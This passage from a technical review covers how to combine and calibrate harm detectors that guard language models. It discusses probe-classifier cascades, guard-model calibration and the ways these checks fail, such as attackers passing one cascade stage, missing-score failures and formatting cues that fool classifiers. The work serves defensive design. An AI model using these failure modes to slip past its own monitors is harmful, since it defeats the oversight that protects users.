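|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eight, trained on unsafe text only | Toxic or offensive | 0.92 | 0.71 | 0.74 | 0.77 |
| Eight, trained on safe and unsafe text | Toxic or offensive | 0.90 | 0.91 | 0.91 | 0.90 |
| Three public detectors | Hate | 0.93 | 0.92 | 0.84 | 0.91 |
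| Three public detectors | Offensive | 0.96 | 0.95 | 0.92 | 0.92 |

In the first row, the best single detector (for severe toxicity) beats both the average and the maximum of all eight, because including weak detectors made those combinations worse. In the second row, where the detectors are stronger, all methods are within 0.01 of each other. On some narrower tasks with these stronger detectors, the detector built for the task beat every combination. For offensive tweets, the offensive-language detector alone had an AUC of 0.95, against 0.91 for AID.

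The comparison of public detectors is the most useful one for a developer who is buying or downloading classifiers. Averaging their scores was clearly better than taking the highest score, by 0.08 on hate and 0.03 on offensive text, and AID improved on the average by only 0.01. This may be because all three detectors respond to overlapping kinds of abuse, which is when adding scores should work well. Taking the highest score also works less well if the same score means different things on different detectors.

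### Better combination or more training data?

AID may have an advantage over an average because it uses the detectors' scores more effectively, or because it learns something new from the 2,000 labelled sentences. Its weights depend on the embedding, so it uses information from the text as well as the scores.

With two detectors, its formula becomes

*s*(*x*) = *s*₂(*x*) + *w*(*x*)(*s*₁(*x*) − *s*₂(*x*)).

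If *s*₁ is usually higher than *s*₂, AID can raise the score of any text by shifting weight to *s*₁, whatever the detectors found in it. The weight *w*(*x*) is a logistic function of the embedding, the same form as a logistic regression on the text. AID can therefore act as a new text classifier by changing the weights.

An experiment in which Wang and colleagues added detectors one at a time suggests that AID had begun to learn from the text. On toxic-or-offensive text, the offensive-language detector alone had an AUC of 0.62. With only one detector the weight is always 1, so AID had nothing to learn and also scored 0.62. Adding the hate detector, which was hardly better at 0.66, raised the average to 0.64 and the highest score to 0.66, but it raised AID to 0.88. Two such weak scores could in principle complement each other that well, as the earlier section on correlation showed, but only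 if they were related in an unusual way. Learning from the text is a simpler explanation.

The difference between the first two rows of the table supports the same conclusion. The weaker detectors had been trained without safe text, so AID's labelled sentences provided the first direct comparison between safe and unsafe writing. The stronger detectors had already been trained on such comparisons, and with them AID did no better than the average, despite its extra labels. With the weaker detectors, AID needed only a few labels. Its AUC was 0.89 with 200 labelled sentences and 0.92 with 2,000, and it did not improve further with 6,000.

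Wang and colleagues also tried to calculate the theorem's weights without labels for the task, by estimating how likely each text was to come from each source. The two versions of this method had AUCs of 0.64 and 0.55 on toxic-or-offensive text, lower than either averaging the scores or taking the highest one. Wang and colleagues reasonably blame poor estimates of those probabilities, but the result leaves little evidence that the large gain came from the theorem's mechanism rather than the labels.

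A direct test would compare four rules on the same labelled sentences: separate thresholds, a logistic regression on the scores alone, a logistic regression on the embedding alone, and AID. If the regression on the scores beat separate thresholds, the gain would come from combining the scores. The shuffling test described earlier could then show how much of that gain comes from within-class correlation. If the regression on the embedding did as well as AID, the detectors would have added little to the new labels. Wang and colleagues don't report either regression.

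Alon and Kamfonas's gain also came from new information, because their classifier used prompt length, which the perplexity threshold did not. But they chose both that threshold and the classifier's for their F2 scores, so the comparison is fairly even.

R2-Guard provides better evidence that relationships between categories can help. Its label-free version and the highest-score rule use the same component models, and neither gets new labelled text. R2-Guard adds human knowledge as rules, of which the later version has 52, including 17 between categories. Writing these rules and revising them when the categories change also takes work, but it doesn't require labelling thousands of outputs.

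None of the three studies reports recall at a fixed false-alarm rate on text that a language model wrote. AID's main tests used Wikipedia comments and tweets, and the attacks in the other two were prompts. R2-Guard's AUPRC gain of 0.03 to 0.05 could mean a worthwhile increase in recall at a 1% false-alarm rate or none, depending on which part of the precision-recall curve improved.

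## Which detectors are worth combining, and what happens when one fails?

A second detector helps most when it is accurate and its scores correlate only weakly with the first detector's within each class. Two classifiers that process the same text and learn from the same labelled examples will probably make many of the same mistakes. A score computed from the internal state of the language model that wrote the output might be less correlated.

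### A probe and a text classifier

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has tried combining detectors in a system that blocks help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) compares two kinds of detector.

An *external classifier* is a separate language model fine-tuned to judge the text of a conversation. Anthropic used a small one, built from Claude Haiku 4.5, and an extra-small one about a third of its size. Both judge the answer together with the user's prompt. Anthropic's previous system judged the two separately, and attackers got past it with answers that looked harmless out of context.

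A *linear probe* works on the language model's *activations*, the long lists of numbers that the model computes at every token. The probe multiplies each number by a learned weight and adds up the results:

*z* = *w*₁*a*₁ + *w*₂*a*₂ + … + *b*, and probability of harm = 1 / (1 + exp(−*z*)).

Here the *a*s are the activations from all the model's layers, the *w*s are the weights and *b* is a constant. The total *z* is the *logit*, the logarithm of the odds of harm. The model already computes the activations to write its answer, so the probe adds almost no computation. For one open model, Cunningham and colleagues estimate that the probe takes about 377,000 operations per token, compared with 8 billion for a small external classifier.

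A single odd token could trigger such a probe, so its logits were averaged over 16 tokens during training. Training also gave more weight to the tokens with the highest harm scores, because a conversation labelled harmful may begin harmlessly. The probe performed best with both changes and worst with neither.

The test used about 7,000 conversations in which people tried to get past Anthropic's safeguards. An attack succeeded if the answer was harmful and the detector never flagged it. Each detector used a threshold at which it flagged 0.1% of WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations. The probe let through about 1.4% of attacks, fewer than the extra-small classifier and almost as few as the small one. However, it flagged more harmless scientific requests.

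They then combined pairs of detectors with a weighted average of logits,

*z* = α*z*₁ + (1 − α)*z*₂.

Combining the probe with the small classifier gave the lowest attack success rate, substantially lower than either gave alone. Combining the two external classifiers gave only a modest improvement. Cunningham and colleagues chose the weight α separately for each pair on the test data, which slightly overstates the pairs' performance, but equal weights did nearly as well for the probe and the small classifier.

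They attribute the gain to the probe picking up different signals. On the attack conversations, the probe's scores had a lower rank correlation with the small classifier's scores than the extra-small classifier's did. That probably accounts for part of the gain, but the probe was also a better detector than the extra-small classifier, so adding it to the small classifier would have helped more even at the same correlation. A cleaner test would pair the small classifier with a second external classifier as good as the probe.

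The correlation was also measured on attacks, while the threshold depends on harmless conversations. In the running example, correlation on harmless conversations lowered the sum's recall much more than correlation on harmful ones. Poh and Bengio found that the two correlations usually go together in biometrics, which is somewhat reassuring, but measuring both would be better.

### From a pair to a cascade

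Running an external classifier on every conversation is expensive. A *cascade* avoids most of the cost by using a cheap detector to decide which conversations need a closer look. In the version that Anthropic built for Claude Sonnet 4.5, the probe scores every conversation as the model writes. If its score passes a threshold, the external classifier scores the conversation too, and the system computes

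final score = 0.55 × probe logit + 0.45 × classifier logit.

A second threshold on this joint score determines whether the system refuses. Anthropic ran the system on a month of real traffic from December 2025. The probe sent about 5.5% of traffic to the external classifier, and the system flagged 0.05%. The table compares the system with Anthropic's earlier designs. A serious vulnerability is an attack that got detailed answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions.

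| System | Relative computing cost | Refusals on real traffic | Serious vulnerabilities | Attack queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100% | 0.073% | 13 | 695,000 |
| One classifier for the whole exchange | 150% | 0.038% | 2 | 226,000 |
| Cascade of two external classifiers | 27.8% | 0.036% | 5 | 569,000 |
| Cascade of probe and external classifier | 3.5% | 0.050% | 1 | 198,000 |

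The final system clearly uses much less compute, but the improvement in refusal rate is harder to interpret. Cunningham and colleagues compare the final system's 0.05% refusal rate with the 0.38% that Anthropic reported for its original system in 2025. But their own implementation of that original design refused only 0.073%, and both intermediate systems refused less than the final one.

The single vulnerability is also weak evidence that the final system is the hardest to break. If people had found vulnerabilities at the same rate as in the earlier cascade, they would have found 1.7 on average in 198,000 queries, and at most one about 48% of the time. Even at the oldest system's rate, they would have found at most one about 12% of the time. Anthropic also changed the questions, the rewards and the protected model between tests. The results are consistent with a system that is about as robust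 as its predecessors and uses a small fraction of the compute, which would still be a good result.

### What a cascade cannot recover

A cascade is a kind of AND rule, because it refuses only if the first-stage probe passes the conversation on and the second-stage external classifier also scores it high enough. An attacker therefore needs to get past only one of the two. The classifier never receives conversations that stay below the probe's threshold, so however good it is, the cascade's recall can't exceed the share of harmful outputs that the probe passes on.

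In the running example, suppose *s*₁ is the first stage and the system computes *s*₂ only for outputs that pass it. The final threshold on the sum keeps overall false alarms at 1%.

| Harmless outputs passed on | Harmful outputs passed on | Final recall |
|---|---|---|
| 100% (no cascade) | 100% | 69% |
| 10% | 76% | 65% |
| 5.5% | 66% | 60% |

A lenient first threshold cuts the second detector's work by about 90% but lowers recall by four or five percentage points. Anthropic's probe keeps scoring until the answer ends, so it has repeated chances to pass a conversation to the second detector.

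Google DeepMind uses a different cascade to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes a system with two thresholds on a probe's score. The system allows prompts below the lower threshold, flags those above the upper one, and sends the rest to a language model. This avoids running the language model on obvious attacks and obviously harmless prompts, but the language model can't correct a false alarm that scores above the upper threshold. Anthropic's cascade can correct such an error because it averages the logits of both stages for every conversation the probe sends to the second stage.

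A cascade that screened prompts with a probe and sent about 8% of them to Gemini 2.5 Flash had a lower error than using Flash for everything, at roughly a fiftieth of the cost, although the error bars were wide. The error measure weights a false alarm on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as a miss, so the error can be low even when many attacks are missed. The probe missed 26% of attacks spread over several turns and 42% of attacks that Gemini had rewritten as stories. Flash can catch these only if their probe scores fall between the two thresholds.

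A later stage can also discard correct detections from an earlier one. In *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response*, Canale (2026) simulated a large company's network and had language models review the alerts. The models closed about 90% of the false alarms, but they also closed every alert for between 12 and 17 of the 39 detected attacks. In a later design, the riskiest alerts went straight to human analysts, so only 25 of 127 detected attacks depended on the language model. The model lost none of those 25, but it lost four attacks in a further set of simulations.

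### One internal feature or many

Anthropic's probe uses thousands of internal numbers, called activations, from every layer of the model, and it performed worse as Cunningham and colleagues removed layers. Monitoring a single feature with a known meaning would be simpler. A *sparse autoencoder* is a network that rewrites a model's activations as a long list of features, only a few of which are active at once. Many of these features have a recognisable meaning, so a developer could, for example, set a threshold on the one for dangerous pathogens.

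In *Using Dictionary Learning Features as Classifiers* (2024), Bricken, Marcus and colleagues at Anthropic compared logistic regression on many features with small decision trees that use only a few. They called the results preliminary. The trees had lower AUCs but were much easier to understand. One simplified tree used just three features, all about pathogens and how people handle them. Logistic regression on the features was roughly as good as logistic regression on the raw activations, and better on prompts translated into other languages or encodings, with an AUC of 0.96 against 0.90.

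Using many features also gives a classifier more chances to learn chance patterns in its training data. One feature with a large weight towards "harmless" responded to instructions about academic formatting, which happened to be more common in the harmless training prompts. When Bricken and colleagues added such instructions to 300 harmful prompts, the classifier judged almost all of them harmless. The classifier that used raw activations made the same mistake. Two detectors with different inputs can therefore share an error when they learn from the same examples. Anthropic's later probe and external classifiers also share most of their training data, so they could share a weakness of this kind.

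A detector that relies on a single feature may fail because an attack can switch that feature off. *Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators* (2026) studies features that change when someone disguises a harmful request, and finds that attacks often suppress features that were active in the original request. A threshold on one of those features would miss the disguised version, but a score over many features might still catch it.

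How researchers select features also matters. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), which is not about safety, selects 1, 20 or 100 features by how much each one reveals about the label on its own. *Representation Redistribution in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) fits all the features together on 900 harmful and 900 benign prompts, with a penalty that pushes many weights to zero. Only the second method can select a feature because it corrects another, even if it is useless alone, like the profanity score in the earlier example.

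A probe also has to combine its results across tokens, which involves a choice similar to the one between a joint score and an OR rule. Kramár and colleagues tested this on prompts padded with huge amounts of code.

| How the probe combines tokens | Long attacks missed | Long harmless prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Average over all tokens | 99.1% | 0.5% |
| Highest-scoring tokens | 0.0% | 44.0% |
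| Highest average over ten neighbouring tokens | 3.0% | 1.2% |

The plain average dilutes a short harmful passage until it disappears. Using the highest-scoring tokens is close to an OR rule over hundreds of thousands of tokens, so false alarms accumulate. The same probe flagged only 1.9% of short harmless prompts. Averaging over a few neighbouring tokens before taking the highest value avoids most of both problems. (The three probes also differ in other ways, so the method of combining tokens may not explain the whole difference.)

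### Three detectors that return five scores

Several scores may come from copies of the same detector. In *Fusion Under Component Failure*, Singh, Verma and colleagues (2026) combined five scores to detect AI-generated images, three of which came from copies of one detector, AIDE, trained on different images. Removing two of those copies left the AUC unchanged to four decimal places, although they took up about two-thirds of the running time.

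Those two copies clearly share errors. They disagreed on 14.1% of images, but their published precision and recall imply that they would disagree on about 28% if their errors were independent within each class. The average pair of scores disagreed on 34.2% of images, but that comparison alone wouldn't prove that the copies share errors, because disagreement depends partly on how often each detector flags anything.

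Singh and colleagues conclude that independent errors come from different architectures rather than different training runs, but their data only partly support this. The third copy of AIDE has the same architecture as the other two, yet removing its score reduced performance more than removing any other. It was trained on images from an older type of generator, the same type that produced the fake faces in the test. Training data can evidently also make a detector worth adding.

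They also compared ways of combining the five scores on 2,000 faces, half of them real.

| Rule | AUC | Accuracy at a threshold of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Best single score | 0.996 | 94.7% |
| Highest score | 0.963 | 71.9% |
| Average | 0.991 | 87.1% |
| Learned combination, fitted on other images | 0.990 | 94.7% |
| Logistic regression, fitted on these faces | 0.999 | 98.2% |

Singh and colleagues call the highest-score rule catastrophic because it was 22.9 points less accurate than the learned combination they had deployed. One detector wrongly flagged 396 of the 1,000 real faces at a threshold of 0.5, and the highest-score rule also flags all 396.

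Much of the loss probably comes from the threshold. The rule's AUC of 0.963 means it ranks most images correctly, and if the scores followed bell curves with equal spreads, a well-chosen threshold would give about 90% accuracy. Separate thresholds would also have allowed a stricter one for the detector that flagged too much. A better threshold wouldn't recover all of the loss, because the rule would still rank images less well than the best single score.

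The learned combination beat the best single score only after Singh and colleagues refitted it on the faces. All these accuracies may be inflated, because the real and fake images had different JPEG compression settings and a program could tell them apart from those settings alone. On a second set of 80 screenshots, every method's results were consistent with guessing.

Detectors that make different errors are good candidates for a joint score but can be a poor choice for an AND rule. *Abductive Corroboration of Probabilistic AI Models for Forensic Synthetic Media Detection* (2026) reports that requiring two detectors to agree cut false alarms from 28% to 2% on a set of 400 images. Requiring agreement between the two most dissimilar detectors removed every false alarm, but recall was only 7.5%. Lower thresholds might have raised recall.

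In Canale's network simulation, a system counts related signals as separate evidence. Many rules watch the same activity, but the standard method for combining signals assumes they are independent. It combines signals with strengths *w*₁ and *w*₂ into a risk of 1 − (1 − *w*₁)(1 − *w*₂), so two signals of 0.5 give a risk of 0.75.

| Method | Recall | False alarms per day | Recall within 10 false alarms per day |
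|---|---|---|---|
| Count every rule | 62% | 290 | 10% |
| Count independent detectors | 58% | 78 | 18% |
| Highest signal | 16% | 0.9 | 16% |
| Count every rule, but discount rules that fire often | 62% | 30 | 49% |

Counting detectors instead of rules removed almost three-quarters of the false alarms but lowered recall by four points. The last column gives a fairer comparison, since the methods otherwise run at very different false-alarm rates, and it shows a real but modest improvement. Discounting common signals helped far more. A rule that fires constantly on ordinary activity has a low likelihood ratio, so it should count for little even if it is independent of the others. These results come from simulated networks with unusually complete logs, and Canale treats the positive results as best cases.

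### When a detector returns nothing

A joint score needs some way to handle a missing component. Singh and colleagues' system originally recorded a failed detector's score as 0, which also meant "certainly real", so every failure counted as strong evidence that the image was genuine. They changed the system to record the score as missing and left the learned combination to handle it.

That combination was a set of boosted trees, which send missing values down a default branch. The default makes sense only if the training data included missing scores, and here it had not. With all five scores missing, the trees gave a 99.95% probability that the image was AI-generated. (The deployed system refuses to answer in that case, but it did answer when only some scores were missing.)

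No detector failed on any of the 2,080 test images, so Singh and colleagues made 14 awkward files to cause failures. On a single-pixel image, four of the five scores were missing and the fifth gave a 1.9% probability that the image was AI-generated, yet the combined probability was 99.85%. On a long strip three pixels high, the two remaining scores were 28% and 22%, yet the combined probability was 99.91%.

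The three AIDE scores failed together both times because they share a preprocessing step. Tests that remove scores independently at random will therefore underestimate the danger of such failures. In one such test, with half the scores missing, accuracy fell from 98.1% to 73.3%. Replacing each missing score with that detector's average raised accuracy to 83.7%, and refitting the trees on data with missing scores raised it to 90.8%.

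Singh and colleagues recommend handling failures outside the learned model, by giving no verdict unless at least two different architectures have returned a score. They say this prevents both errors, but it fixes only the single-pixel case. Two architectures had returned scores for the strip, so this rule would still allow a verdict. The correct result came from a second rule, which averages the remaining scores and gives 25%.

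Simpler rules fail in more predictable ways. If a missing score counts as 0, an OR rule misses only the harm that only the failed detector would have caught, while an AND rule stops flagging anything. A cascade is just as fragile at its first stage, because if the probe always returns 0, no conversation reaches the external classifier. Cunningham and colleagues found in their own testing that infrastructure bugs could let users bypass the safeguards, however good the classifiers were. In a cascade like theirs, it would be safer to send a conversation to the external classifier whenever the probe's score is missing, and to rely on that classifier's score alone.

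## Do the scores mean what they say?

The same score can mean different things on different detectors, which makes their scores hard to combine. Calibration gives the scores a common meaning, so that a fraction *p* of the outputs with a calibrated score of *p* are harmful.

### Checking scores against outcomes

To check calibration, a developer labels a sample of outputs, groups them by score, and compares each group's average score with the share of its outputs labeled harmful. Here is an invented example with 1,000 outputs.

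| Score | Outputs | Average score | Share harmful | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.2 | 600 | 0.05 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| 0.2 to 0.4 | 100 | 0.30 | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| 0.4 to 0.6 | 100 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| 0.6 to 0.8 | 80 | 0.70 | 0.45 | 0.25 |
| 0.8 to 1 | 120 | 0.95 | 0.75 | 0.20 |

The scores are too high in every group. They add up to 280, but only 189 outputs are harmful. *Calibrate-Extrapolate* (2024), a paper on estimating how common something is in a dataset, calls it naive to add up scores as if they were probabilities.

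The *expected calibration error*, or ECE, is the average gap, weighted by the number of outputs in each group:

ECE = the sum over groups of (outputs in group / all outputs) × |share harmful − average score|.

In the example it is 9.1%. Groups with few outputs barely affect the ECE, so *Confidence Calibration of Deep Learning Systems* (2026) prefers groups of equal size. Equal groups help less in moderation, where harmful outputs are so rare that nearly all scores should be close to zero. The few scores near a threshold then have little effect on the ECE under either grouping. In the extreme case, if 1 in 1,000 outputs is harmful, a classifier that scores every output 0.001 has an ECE of zero but detects no harmful outputs. *Improved Confidence Estimates for Black-Box Large Language Models* (2026) makes the same point about any classifier that always returns the base rate.

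Studies of guard models usually group verdicts by *confidence*, the probability of whichever verdict the model chose. An "unsafe" probability of 0.1 therefore counts as 90% confidence in "safe". With this grouping, overconfidence in one verdict can cancel out underconfidence in the other. Suppose a guard gives 100 "unsafe" verdicts and 100 "safe" verdicts, all with 90% confidence, and 80 of the "unsafe" verdicts and all of the "safe" ones are correct. Overall accuracy is 90%, which matches the confidence, so the ECE is zero. Yet only 80% of the texts with a harm score of 0.9 are harmful.

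### Temperature scaling

The usual remedy for poor calibration is *temperature scaling*, which divides the logit *z* (the log-odds of harm) by a number *T*:

new score = 1 / (1 + exp(−*z*/*T*)).

A developer uses labelled data to choose *T*, typically picking the value that makes the observed labels most probable. If *T* is above 1, every score moves towards 0.5. With *T* = 2, for example, 0.95 becomes 0.81 and 0.05 becomes 0.19.

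This works for scores that are too extreme, but the scores in the table are too high. Setting *T* = 2 would raise the ECE from 9.1% to about 16%, mainly because the scores of the 600 outputs in the lowest group would move further from that group's true rate of 3%. *Platt scaling* also adds a constant, replacing *z* with *az* + *b*. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) describes temperature scaling as the special case in which that constant is zero. If every output has its group's average score, setting *a* = 0.8 and *b* = −1 lowers the ECE to about 1.4%.

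### Rescaling one score or several

Temperature scaling never changes the order of a single classifier's scores, and neither does Platt scaling as long as *a* is positive. Separate thresholds therefore give the same decisions as before if we rescale each threshold in the same way as its scores. Temperature scaling with *T* = 2 turns a threshold of 0.8 into 0.67.

Rules that compare or combine scores don't have this protection. In the next table, only the hate score changes, with *T* = 2.

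| | Text A | Text B |
|---|---|---|
| Original hate and violence scores | 0.90, 0.30 | 0.30, 0.85 |
| Highest score | 0.90 | 0.85 |
| Sum | 1.20 | 1.15 |
| Product | 0.27 | 0.26 |
| Scores after rescaling hate | 0.75, 0.30 | 0.40, 0.85 |
| Highest score | 0.75 | 0.85 |
| Sum | 1.05 | 1.25 |
| Product | 0.23 | 0.34 |

The change moves Text B into first place, ahead of Text A, under all three rules. No new threshold on the combined score can restore the old order. *Selective Prediction and Uncertainty-Aware Referral for Pap Smear Classification* (2026) similarly warns that calibrating several classifiers separately before averaging their probabilities may change the result.

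A weighted sum of logits is an exception if the developer refits the weights. If one logit is halved, doubling its weight leaves the sum unchanged, and adding a constant to a logit only shifts the threshold. Logistic regression on the logits can therefore correct for this kind of miscalibration without a separate step for each score.

### The probability of any harm

Even perfectly calibrated category scores don't determine how likely an output is to be harmful in at least one way. If 100 outputs all score 0.5 for hate and 0.5 for violence, calibration requires 50 to be hateful and 50 to be violent, but it doesn't determine whether they are the same 50.

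| | Hateful and violent | Only hateful | Only violent | Neither | Probability of any harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The harms always coincide | 50 | 0 | 0 | 50 | 0.5 |
| The harms are independent | 25 | 25 | 25 | 25 | 0.75 |
| The harms never coincide | 0 | 50 | 50 | 0 | 1.0 |

As with an OR rule's false alarms, the lower limit is the highest category probability, and the upper limit is the sum of all the category probabilities, or 1 if the sum exceeds 1. For thirteen categories that each score 0.1, the limits are 0.1 and 1.

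The probability that an output belongs to at least one of two harm categories depends on how often the harms occur together among outputs with the same scores. This is different from the within-class correlation of the scores. When one category contains the other, as hate contains hate/threatening, the probability of either is the probability of the broader category. Hate and violence are not nested, so measuring their overlap requires labelled outputs.

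### Noisy-OR and double counting

The formula that combined security signals in Canale's network simulation is called *noisy-OR*. It assumes independence, and for *n* categories it gives

probability of any harm = 1 − (1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂)…(1 − *p*ₙ).

*Practical Issues in Constructing a Bayes' Belief Network* (2013) credits the formula to Judea Pearl and adds a factor, 1 − *p*₀, for causes not on the list.

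If a text scores 0.6 for hate and 0.6 for hate/threatening, noisy-OR gives 0.84. The correct answer is 0.6, so the formula has counted the same evidence twice.

*On the Aggregation of Rules for Knowledge Graph Completion* (Betz, Lüdtke and colleagues, 2023) gives an example from a program that guesses missing facts. Three rules predict that Anna works for Google, with confidences of 0.64, 0.44 and 0.41. The first applies because she was an intern there, and the others because her university is in the same place as the company and because the two cooperate. Combining the three confidences with noisy-OR gives 0.88, while taking the highest gives 0.64. But universities tend to cooperate with nearby companies, so the last two rules partly repeat each other. The paper shows that taking the highest confidence amounts to assuming that the rules depend on each other as strongly as their probabilities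 allow. It also proposes a compromise, which is to apply noisy-OR to only a few of the strongest rules.

Noisy-OR is a worse fit for several detectors of the same harm. Suppose 10% of outputs are harmful and two calibrated detectors both return 0.6. The probability of harm is still 0.6 if the second detector is a copy of the first, but about 0.95 if their scores are independent within each class (harmful and harmless), because each score then multiplies the odds of harm by 13.5. Noisy-OR gives 0.84 in both cases. It also treats a low score as weak evidence of harm. It combines two scores of 0.1 into 0.19, although a calibrated score equal to the base rate is no evidence either way.

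*Split the Labor* (2026) lists what the formula leaves out, including false-positive rates, evidence against a conclusion, and any discount for dependence between sources. *Fusing Data with Correlations* (2015) gives an example of such a discount. Four of five sources make the same claim, but three of them are correlated, so their agreement adds less to the probability that the claim is true than it would if they were independent.

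Small calibration errors also accumulate. If a text scores 0.03 in each of thirteen categories, noisy-OR gives a joint score of about 0.33. If each of those scores should have been 0.003, the joint score should have been about 0.04.

A combined score therefore needs its own calibration, even when every component is calibrated. The developer can label each output harmful if it is harmful in any respect and harmless otherwise, compute the combined scores, and apply Platt scaling to them. The result can be read as an estimated probability of harm, but the ranking doesn't change, so an output that ranks too high because of double counting will still rank too high. Fixing the ranking requires combining the component scores differently.

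### How well calibrated are guard models?

*On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation* (Liu, Huang and colleagues, 2024) tested nine open guard models on twelve benchmarks. The researchers regard an expected calibration error (ECE) above 10% as poor. On users' prompts, the average ECE ranged from 14.4% for WildGuard to 28.5% for the first Llama Guard. On models' responses, it ranged from 11.4% for MD-Judge to 28.0% for HarmBench-Llama. Several guards gave most of their verdicts with more than 90% confidence. The study left out commercial moderation services, so it does not test OpenAI's claim that its 2024 scores are calibrated.

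The averages hide large differences between datasets. Llama Guard's ECE was 9.0% on OpenAI's moderation dataset and 68.1% on HarmBench. HarmBench contains only harmful requests, so a high ECE there mostly means that the guard confidently passed many of them. WildGuard had the reverse pattern, with 33.8% on OpenAI's dataset and 6.3% on HarmBench.

Calibration also depended on which model wrote the response. For responses to jailbreak prompts (attempts to get around a model's safeguards), Llama Guard 2 had an ECE of 5.8% when Qwen wrote the response and 39.4% when Zephyr did. Some of these subsets may be small, but a developer who switches chatbot models should still recheck the guard's calibration.

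One test suggests that a response score partly reflects the prompt. Liu and colleagues replaced responses with a single space, which can't be harmful. Llama Guard 3 gave this blank response an average "safe" probability of 62.9% after safe prompts, but only 16.4% after unsafe ones.

Liu and colleagues report that under jailbreak attacks, WildGuard had an F1 of 92.8% on prompts and an ECE of 34.9%. With that F1, at least 86.6% of its verdicts were right. Overconfidence can't add more to the ECE than the share of wrong verdicts, so it explains at most 13.4 points. If both figures are correct, most of the calibration error came from verdicts that were right more often than their confidence implied, even though the paper describes the general problem as overconfidence.

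Temperature scaling helped only a little. Liu and colleagues chose each guard's temperature on one small dataset, XSTest, and used it everywhere. Llama Guard's average ECE on responses fell from 22.7% to 19.4%, while MD-Judge's rose from 11.4% to 14.5%. They also tried *contextual calibration*, which needs no labelled data because it measures a guard's bias on a blank input and corrects for it. This slightly lowered average ECE on prompts for five of six guards but raised WildGuard's from 14.4% to 24.1%. It often made calibration on responses worse, raising MD-Judge's ECE to 33.3%.

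Newer guards have similar problems. *Safety Reconstructed* compares thirteen models on seven datasets and reports average ECEs between 8.8% and 25.8%. Qwen3Guard 8B had the best average AUPRC but an ECE of 13.8%. Llama Guard 4's ECE was moderately worse than Llama Guard 3's (12.7% versus 9.5%), but its error was more than three times as large on a measure that heavily penalises confident mistakes.

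LLaDA-Guard, the model that the paper introduces, had the lowest ECE. It hides some words of a text and compares how well it can reconstruct them under two assumptions, that the text is unsafe and that it is safe. The difference estimates the logarithm of a likelihood ratio. This approach seems promising for calibration, though the developers ran the comparison themselves and LLaDA-Guard's ECE still reached 16% on OpenAI's dataset.

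### Calibration and error rates in Safety-Flag

*Safety-Flag* (Hu, 2026) tested six general-purpose language models and four guard models on the same items from seven safety benchmarks. Each benchmark supplied about 200 items, half harmful and half benign. The general-purpose models had to either flag or pass each item, and Hu used the probability of the chosen option as their confidence. For temperature scaling, Hu chose one temperature per model using half of the items and measured the expected calibration error (ECE) on the other half.

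| Model | Benign items flagged | Harmful items missed | ECE before scaling | ECE after scaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 27.2% | 7.5% | 16.9% | 3.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 15.1% | 26.1% | 19.4% | 5.1% |
| Mistral-7B | 40.3% | 10.2% | 19.8% | 3.5% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 9.8% | 54.1% | 12.5% | 4.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 84.8% | 7.7% | 36.8% | 11.8% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 18.6% | 8.7% | 12.5% | 3.8% |

In Hu's study, temperature scaling reduced the ECE by a factor of 2.8 to 6.0 without changing any labels. The reduction was far larger than in Liu and colleagues' study, probably because Hu chose the temperatures on the same mixture of benchmarks as the test items. A temperature chosen on a different dataset is much less reliable.

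Llama still flagged 85% of benign items after scaling, because scaling improved the calibration of its scores without changing its verdicts. Its accuracy was only 54%, so well-calibrated confidence in those verdicts would be close to 50%, and its best temperature of 9 moved most scores towards 0.5.

OLMo had the lowest ECE of the five models that Hu ranked, yet it missed 54% of harmful items, more than any other. Hu left Qwen2.5-32B out of the ranking because it ran only once and at mixed numerical precision. The overall ECE doesn't show that OLMo was much less well calibrated on harmful items, where its ECE was 31.0%, than on benign ones, where it was 6.3%. Llama had the opposite pattern, with an ECE of 3.0% on harmful items and 73.0% on benign ones.

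A model can also have a low ECE even if its confidence is a poor guide to which of its answers are wrong. If people reviewed the half of the items on which each model was least confident, Gemma's error rate on the other half would be 8.4%, down from 17.3% on all items. OLMo's would fall only from 32.2% to 24.7%. Temperature scaling can't improve either result because it doesn't change which items are in each half.

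The four guards had false alarm rates between 4% and 19%, compared with 33% for the average general model, and their calibration errors were also lower. Their miss rates ranged from 10.9% for WildGuard to 50.2% for ShieldGemma, whose policy covers only four kinds of harm. WildGuard and Aegis were trained on data that overlaps with two of the benchmarks, so their results may overstate their performance.

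These numbers are a poor basis for a purchase. The six general models are open and small by current standards, and the test items are all single turns in English. The prompt format also mattered a lot. "Flag" was always option A, and when Hu swapped the letters in a test on three of the benchmarks, Llama's false-alarm rate on XSTest fell from 97% to 33%. On a set of moral judgments, OLMo went from missing 80% of harmful items to missing 2%, while flagging 73% of benign ones. Some of the models' apparent caution or leniency is therefore a bias toward one answer letter.

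### Prevalence, categories and languages

Balanced test data creates another problem, because a score that is calibrated when half of all items are harmful will be far too high in ordinary traffic. If harmful outputs become rarer but each class otherwise looks the same,

new odds of harm = old odds × (new ratio of harmful to harmless / old ratio).

If a classifier is calibrated on balanced data, a score of 0.95 means odds of 19 to 1 that a text is harmful. If only 1 in 1,000 outputs is harmful, the same score means odds of 19 to 999, or a probability of just under 2%. LLaDA-Guard's formula for turning its score into a probability also assumes equal numbers of safe and unsafe texts, so it needs the same correction for the actual rate of harmful text. Platt scaling can make this correction through its constant term, but temperature scaling can't because it always leaves a score of 0.5 unchanged.

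A change in prevalence doesn't affect how texts rank on a single score, as with the risk score earlier. But each category needs its own correction, which can change how texts rank on a combined score. Suppose a text scores 0.95 for self-harm and 0.80 for violence, both calibrated on balanced data. If self-harm occurs in 0.04% of traffic and violence in 1%, the corrected probabilities are about 0.8% and 3.9%, so violence now has the higher score. Separate thresholds would only need to be converted to the corrected scale, although a developer may want a different threshold when missing a harm would be especially serious.

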